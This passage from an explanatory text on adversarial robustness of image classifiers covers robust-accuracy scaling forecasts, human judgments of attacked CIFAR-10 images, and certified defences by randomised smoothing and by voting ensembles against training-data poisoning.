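loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

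Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the study's best network used. On 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024, that would take roughly 3,000 years. The forecast extrapolates a long way from networks with robust accuracy below 75%, and it assumes WideResNets and the training methods of the time, so a better method could change it.

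Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network had misclassified. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. People did much better on the same images before the attack, so the perturbations had obscured or changed what they saw.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. An altered picture of a horse, for instance, might look like another animal.

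If people correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast. Nobody tested that assumption, so the true figure could be lower. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, and an adversary who could optimise images against a particular person might cause more errors.

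The invalid images explain only part of the network's failures. They make up about 7% of the test set, while another 19% is attacked images that count as valid but that the network misclassified. Leaving out the invalid images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Defences could still improve, but to score 100% on this benchmark, a network would have to assign some images to classes that people no longer see in them.

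### Whether robust networks see the same categories as people

The "deceptive" images suggest that robust networks and people make some of the same mistakes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how far this agreement goes. They compared pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. Using an image generator trained on ImageNet, they searched for images that one network in a pair confidently classified as, say, "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten judgments per image.

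Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these judgments, which is about chance. The images were not simply ambiguous, because the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average across the four networks had to be 50%, since every answer agreed with exactly one network in the pair, but individual networks could have scored higher or lower, and none stood out. Reznik and colleagues estimated by simulation that a network whose categories matched people's would have scored about 86%.

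Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement with participants.

These results are compatible with the deceptive images on CIFAR-10, because adversarial training controls the network's answers only within a distance ε of photographs and does not determine where the boundary between two classes runs farther away. All the networks were trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, so training for other kinds of robustness might give a different result.

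### Certificates from random noise

Attacks can only lower an estimate of robustness, so a guarantee requires a proof. A small convolutional network from 2020 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The strongest attack on record leaves it with 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above the proven minimum. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size by changing how they classify. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p of at least one half, no perturbation with an l2 size smaller than

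radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case among all networks that return the class for 90% of the noisy copies. This is the network whose percentage falls fastest as the image moves, and its boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. The boundary must be 0.64 from the image for 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side, so more than half remain there until the image has moved 0.64. Every other network with the same 90% does at least as well.

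Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so developers estimate a lower bound from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 when σ is 0.5. A much larger radius needs stronger noise, but at this σ the noise on a CIFAR-10 image already has a typical l2 size of about 28, and more noise would remove detail that the network needs.

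An l2 change of size 0.64, spread equally over all pixel values, alters each one by just under three grey levels. The certificate therefore does not cover the usual l-infinity budget of eight grey levels.

### Certificates for shifted distributions

Kumar and colleagues extended smoothing to an adversary whose budget is shared across images. Their defence adds noise to each image once and classifies the result, so it needs one run of the network per image instead of thousands. The guarantee covers accuracy over a whole distribution, not any single prediction.

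Suppose the adversary moves an image by an l2 distance d. The possible noisy versions of the old and new images overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ. The chance of a correct answer can therefore change by at most the part that does not overlap:

ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2 σ))

The function erf rises from 0 towards 1, and ψ gets less steep as d grows. The average of ψ(d) over all images is therefore never more than ψ of the average distance. If the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between the two distributions is at most ε, it follows that

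accuracy on the shifted distribution ≥ accuracy on the original − ψ(ε)

With σ = 0.5, an average shift of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and an average shift of 0.64 by at most 48. These limits are for the network with noise added, so they don't include the accuracy lost to the noise itself.

On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues compared this guarantee with the accuracy of an undefended network under an attack that skipped images requiring large changes. The guaranteed accuracy was much higher.

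The method also works for changes that greatly alter pixel values. For a colour shift, the noise changes the strength of red, green and blue across the whole image, and distance is measured in those three settings. One version randomly keeps only one colour channel, which guarantees an accuracy of 87.1% however large the colour shift.

The same bound limits what unlearnable examples can do. If a noisy classifier trained on altered images does well on other altered images, its accuracy on the originals can be lower by at most ψ(ε). In experiments, adding the noise protected the developer but substantially reduced overall accuracy. The bound is also weak for the change sizes normally used in papers on unlearnable examples. Changing every value by eight grey levels gives an l2 size of 1.74. With the smoothing noise of 0.4 from the main test, the bound would allow accuracy to drop by 97 percentage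 points.

### Certificates from voting

Voting over separate parts of the training set gives a guarantee against poisoning. A fixed rule assigns each training image to one of, say, 51 subsets based only on the image. The developer trains one network on each subset, and the networks vote on every test image.

Adding or removing one training image affects one subset and so changes at most one vote. In the worst case, the winning class loses that vote to its closest rival, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose "tumour" wins by 34 votes to 17. If an adversary adds or removes any eight images, whatever they contain, "tumour" still wins by at least 26 to 25. A ninth change could reverse the result.

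Altering an image counts as removing one and adding another, because the new version may belong to a different subset. The same vote therefore guarantees the result against only four altered images, whereas the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 altered 500.

More subsets allow wider voting margins, but each network then trains on less data. With 51 subsets, a network trained on CIFAR-10 would see about 980 of the 50,000 images. Even a unanimous vote of all 51 networks would protect against no more than 25 additions or removals, so the method cannot certify anything when an adversary alters the whole training set.
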